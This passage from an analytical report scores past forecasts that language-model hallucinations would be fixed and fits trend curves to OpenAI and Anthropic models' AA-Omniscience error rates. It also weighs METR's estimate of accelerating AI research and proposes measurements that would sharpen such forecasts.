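Both examples are conjecture, and the available evidence covers only parts of them. In a randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

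These figures show that many people do not check, but they do not show that a falling error rate has made people check less. Fewer clicks do not necessarily mean less checking either. Before the summaries existed, people had to click to read any answer, and many presumably believed the first page they opened.

There is less evidence on harder questions. Agnoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people now write longer, more conversational searches, but a longer question is not necessarily a harder one. A shift toward harder questions could matter, because their own audit found that Google's summaries had no citations, and so no links to check, for 17.6% of the high-risk health questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

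## Forecasts of language models' factual errors, past and present

Public forecasts about hallucination began soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the deadlines for several have passed. Most are hard to score because the forecasters seldom named a test, a number or a date.

### Forecasts from 2023

Speaking on a campus in New Delhi in June 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that the company would get the hallucination problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). He was answering a question from Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who had been getting AI systems to invent recipes and considered hallucinations a serious problem in a recipe.

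That puts the deadline between December 2024 and June 2025. The prediction that people would stop talking about hallucinations was wrong. In April 2025 the press reported that o3 gave twice as many wrong answers about people as its predecessor, and later that year OpenAI published an explanation of why models hallucinate.

"A much, much better place" is too vague to score strictly. If it means half as many wrong answers, the SimpleQA results don't show that improvement by the deadline. GPT-4o got 61% of the questions wrong in May 2024, and o3 got 51% wrong in April 2025. But that comparison starts almost a year after the forecast. GPT-5's thinking model, released in August 2025, made errors in 4.5% of its claims in typical ChatGPT conversations, compared with 12.7% for o3. A lenient judge could say that Altman was right about the direction but that his date was slightly too early.

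O'Brien also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who said of hallucination, "This isn't fixable." Bender has been right so far if fixing it means eliminating every false statement. Whether models can be made reliable enough for a particular job depends on the job, and Bender did not give an error rate that would prove her wrong. Suzuki and colleagues object to this type of argument because the fact that some errors are inevitable does not explain how many errors people see in practice.

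Bender's position was more careful than Fortner's 2010 dismissal of speech recognition, since she accepted that developers could make models right more often. She also predicted that the remaining errors would probably be in obscure cases where readers are less likely to notice them. This prediction is easier to test, and it has been fairly accurate for facts. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, while the tests on which they still make many errors cover specialist subjects. The prediction has been less accurate for pictures, where models still miscount objects that anyone can see.

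Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately." That would be true whether the error rate was 50% or 0.01%. Bill Gates wrote that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", a phrase that sets no deadline. Shane Orlick, the president of the AI company Jasper, expected models to keep improving but not necessarily to become perfect. Models have generally improved, as he expected, although some new ones made more errors than those they replaced.

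A single error is enough to confirm a forecast that errors will persist, so such forecasts are much safer than forecasts that errors will end. The sceptics' better record therefore does not show that they understood the pace of improvement better than the optimists did.

### Later forecasts

The next deadline came from a former Google researcher named Habib, whose forecast is the headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024). The year ended in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3. If "solvable" means that developers would know how to build a generally useful chatbot that makes almost no factual errors, the forecast failed. If it means only that some program can avoid false statements, it was already true in 2024, since a program can look up answers in a database and decline all other questions. Habib also told Fortune that models could be useful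 even if the problem wasn't solved, and that making some things up helps when people want new ideas.

The play-money prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8% at one point. It is the only one of these forecasts with a probability, but its creator, who was to decide whether the problem was "fixed", did not state an acceptable error rate. The problem was not fixed by any ordinary standard, since most models still gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience in November 2025.

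In March 2025 the journalist Lance Ulanoff predicted in TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT* that the hallucination rate would fall "well below 1%" in the "not-too-distant future". He cited the leading models' rates of under 2% on Vectara's test of document summaries. Vectara soon switched the test to longer documents, on which GPT-4o's rate was more than six times as high as before.

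The forecast has no date, no named test, and no minimum number of questions the model must answer. Without that minimum, a model that knows very little can meet the forecast by abstaining.

### Fitting a curve to OpenAI's results

The original version of AA-Omniscience has the best data for a numerical forecast, because Artificial Analysis put the same 6,000 questions to several generations of models. The table uses four OpenAI models released about four months apart, plus GPT-6 Astra. Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard gives only enough information for upper limits on GPT-6 Astra's results. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 and at least one other model got 65% right, so it got at most about 65% right and 21% wrong. The hallucination rate again excludes questions answered correctly.

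| Model | Released | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | 38% | 54% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 44% | 45% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About August 2026 | At most 65% | At most 21% | At most 60% |

At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have fitted a curve that levels off at a floor to the first three models. The floor would have been 29% for wrong answers and 78% for the hallucination rate. GPT-6 Astra was below both within a year. A constant proportional decline with no floor would have done little better. It predicts 37% wrong answers for August 2026, compared with 39% for the curve with a floor.

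The measured rate of decline also depends heavily on the choice of models. GPT-5.1 came out a month before GPT-5.2 and got only 32% of the questions wrong, mainly because it abstained more. Measured from o3, wrong answers fell by 59% a year if the last model is GPT-5.1 and by 24% a year if it is GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 itself got 45% wrong at its highest reasoning setting, the one shown in the table, but 38% at the medium setting. Chance explains little of these differences, because Jackson and colleagues ran some models ten times and found that their net scores hardly changed.

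### Forecasts for 2028 and 2031

When the data include GPT-5.5, the formula no longer gives a positive floor for the error rate, so a forecaster who believes in a floor has to assume one. The formula gives a floor only if successive drops get smaller, but the share of wrong answers fell by 4 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and by 8 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

The next table compares a floor of zero with an assumed floor of 10%. Each curve starts at o3 and passes through the last reading shown. For GPT-6 Astra, the calculation uses the upper limits and a date of August 2026.

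| Measure | Last reading | Floor | December 2028 | December 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, out of all questions | GPT-5.5, 37% | 0% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | GPT-5.5, 37% | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | GPT-6 Astra, 21% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | GPT-6 Astra, 21% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.5, 86% | 0% | 83% | 80% |
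| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.5, 86% | 10% | 83% | 80% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra, 60% | 0% | 31% | 13% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra, 60% | 10% | 33% | 19% |

The forecasts for wrong answers range from 4% to 17% in two years and from 0.5% to 12% in five. The two curves that end at GPT-5.5 differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so these results cannot establish which floor is right. By 2031, one curve predicts more than twice as many wrong answers as the other. The true uncertainty is wider than the table's ranges because the floor could be something other than 0% or 10% and the pace could change.

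The hallucination rate barely falls between o3 and GPT-5.5, so extending that trend gives a rate of about 80% even in 2031. This is consistent with the forecast that wrong answers will become much rarer, since a model that gets 83% of the questions right and 14% wrong still has a hallucination rate of about 82%.

In the 2028 forecasts, abstention affects the error rate more than the floor does. Suppose a model in 2028 gets 83% of the questions right. With GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86%, it would get about 15% of all questions wrong. With Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 4.2%, it would get about 0.7% wrong, roughly one-twentieth as many.

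A drop in wrong answers that comes from abstention is a poor basis for a forecast. If wrong answers kept falling as fast as they did between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they would reach about 0.2% in two more years, but a model that got there only by abstaining more would seldom answer difficult questions.

### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

All of these curves are based on the assumption that progress continues at a steady pace. The best evidence against it comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

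The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the earlier figures understated Anthropic's progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

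Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models make this explanation untenable. That makes a real acceleration more likely, though outsiders can't check how large it is.

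The curve through GPT-5.5 with no floor predicts 14% wrong answers in December 2028. If METR's estimate applied to factual errors and the decline became twice as fast from April 2026, the prediction would be 5%. Multipliers of 1.1 and 2.9 would give 12% and 2%. With a floor of 10%, doubling the pace would lower the forecast only from 17% to 12%. These figures may count some of the acceleration twice, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 came out after METR's faster period had begun.

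A doubled pace may not last either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must be making researchers' work about ten times faster to double the overall pace. That speedup would have to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, because each further improvement is harder to find. Cotra still thinks it reasonable to expect better AI to speed up research even more. A forecast for 2031 therefore has to allow for both a slowdown and a much faster pace.

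### Why factual errors may not fall twice as fast

Anthropic's own models provide a direct test of whether the faster pace carries over to facts. These are their results on the original AA-Omniscience questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 33% | 61% |
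| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Claude 4.1 Opus came out in August 2025, before METR's faster period, and Fable 5.1 came out during it. The share of right answers nearly doubled between them, so the newer model clearly has more factual knowledge. The share of wrong answers rose slightly at first and then fell, ending about a quarter lower. The hallucination rate rose throughout. Factual errors in Anthropic's models therefore did not fall at a similar pace during a year in which the company's general progress roughly doubled in speed. Changes in grading could account for a few points, but not for the contrast between right and wrong answers.

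Developers can train a model intensively on a task when a program can check the result, as with much of mathematics and programming. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Factual questions have clear answers too, but better reasoning cannot recover a birthday or a chemical measurement that was missing from the training text.

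Developers also have some choice over whether a model answers when it is unsure. In OpenAI's latest large drop in errors, for example, between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of wrong answers fell by at least 16 percentage points, while the share of right answers rose by at most 8. So at least half of that drop came from more abstentions or partly correct answers. Faster research might help developers train models to judge their own knowledge better, but developers would still decide how cautious to make the models.

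In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found a similar gap between general ability and factual reliability across companies. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on a general index of ability but often answered wrongly when they did not know. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, was weaker on general tasks but more reliable on facts. Because general ability and factual reliability can improve at different rates, the speed of AI development does not by itself guarantee nearly error-free models, as Ulanoff argued it would.

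### Measurements that would narrow the range

An unchanged private test would make the trend easier to measure. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of its original 6,000 questions, so it could keep giving the rest to new models even though it now uses a newer version for its main ranking. The test could measure low error rates even with the easy questions kept. If a model got 5% of the 5,400 private questions wrong, the margin of sampling error would be about 0.6 percentage points. Someone would have to recheck the reference answers as the error rate fell, and use the same grader for old and new models.

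A fixed abstention rule would narrow the range more, since it would prevent a model from lowering its error rate by answering fewer questions. For example, every model could be required to answer every question and state its confidence. The tester would then count errors among the 50%, 80% and 95% of questions on which each model was most confident. If the error rate fell at all three levels, the improvement could not be due to a more cautious model. A forecaster could also make a prediction that is easy to score, for example that the best OpenAI model in December 2028 will be wrong on fewer than 5% of the questions in its most confident 80%.

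Neither test would show how often people encounter errors, because most people do not ask such specialist questions. Measuring that would require a new random sample of real conversations every year, with the users' permission and private details removed. Researchers could run the same old model and the newest model on each year's sample and have people check some of the grader's decisions. A rise in the old model's error rate would probably mean that people were asking harder questions. If the new model did better than the old one on the same questions, the technology would have improved. At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 10,000 independent claims would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a sample with several claims from each conversation would need to be larger.
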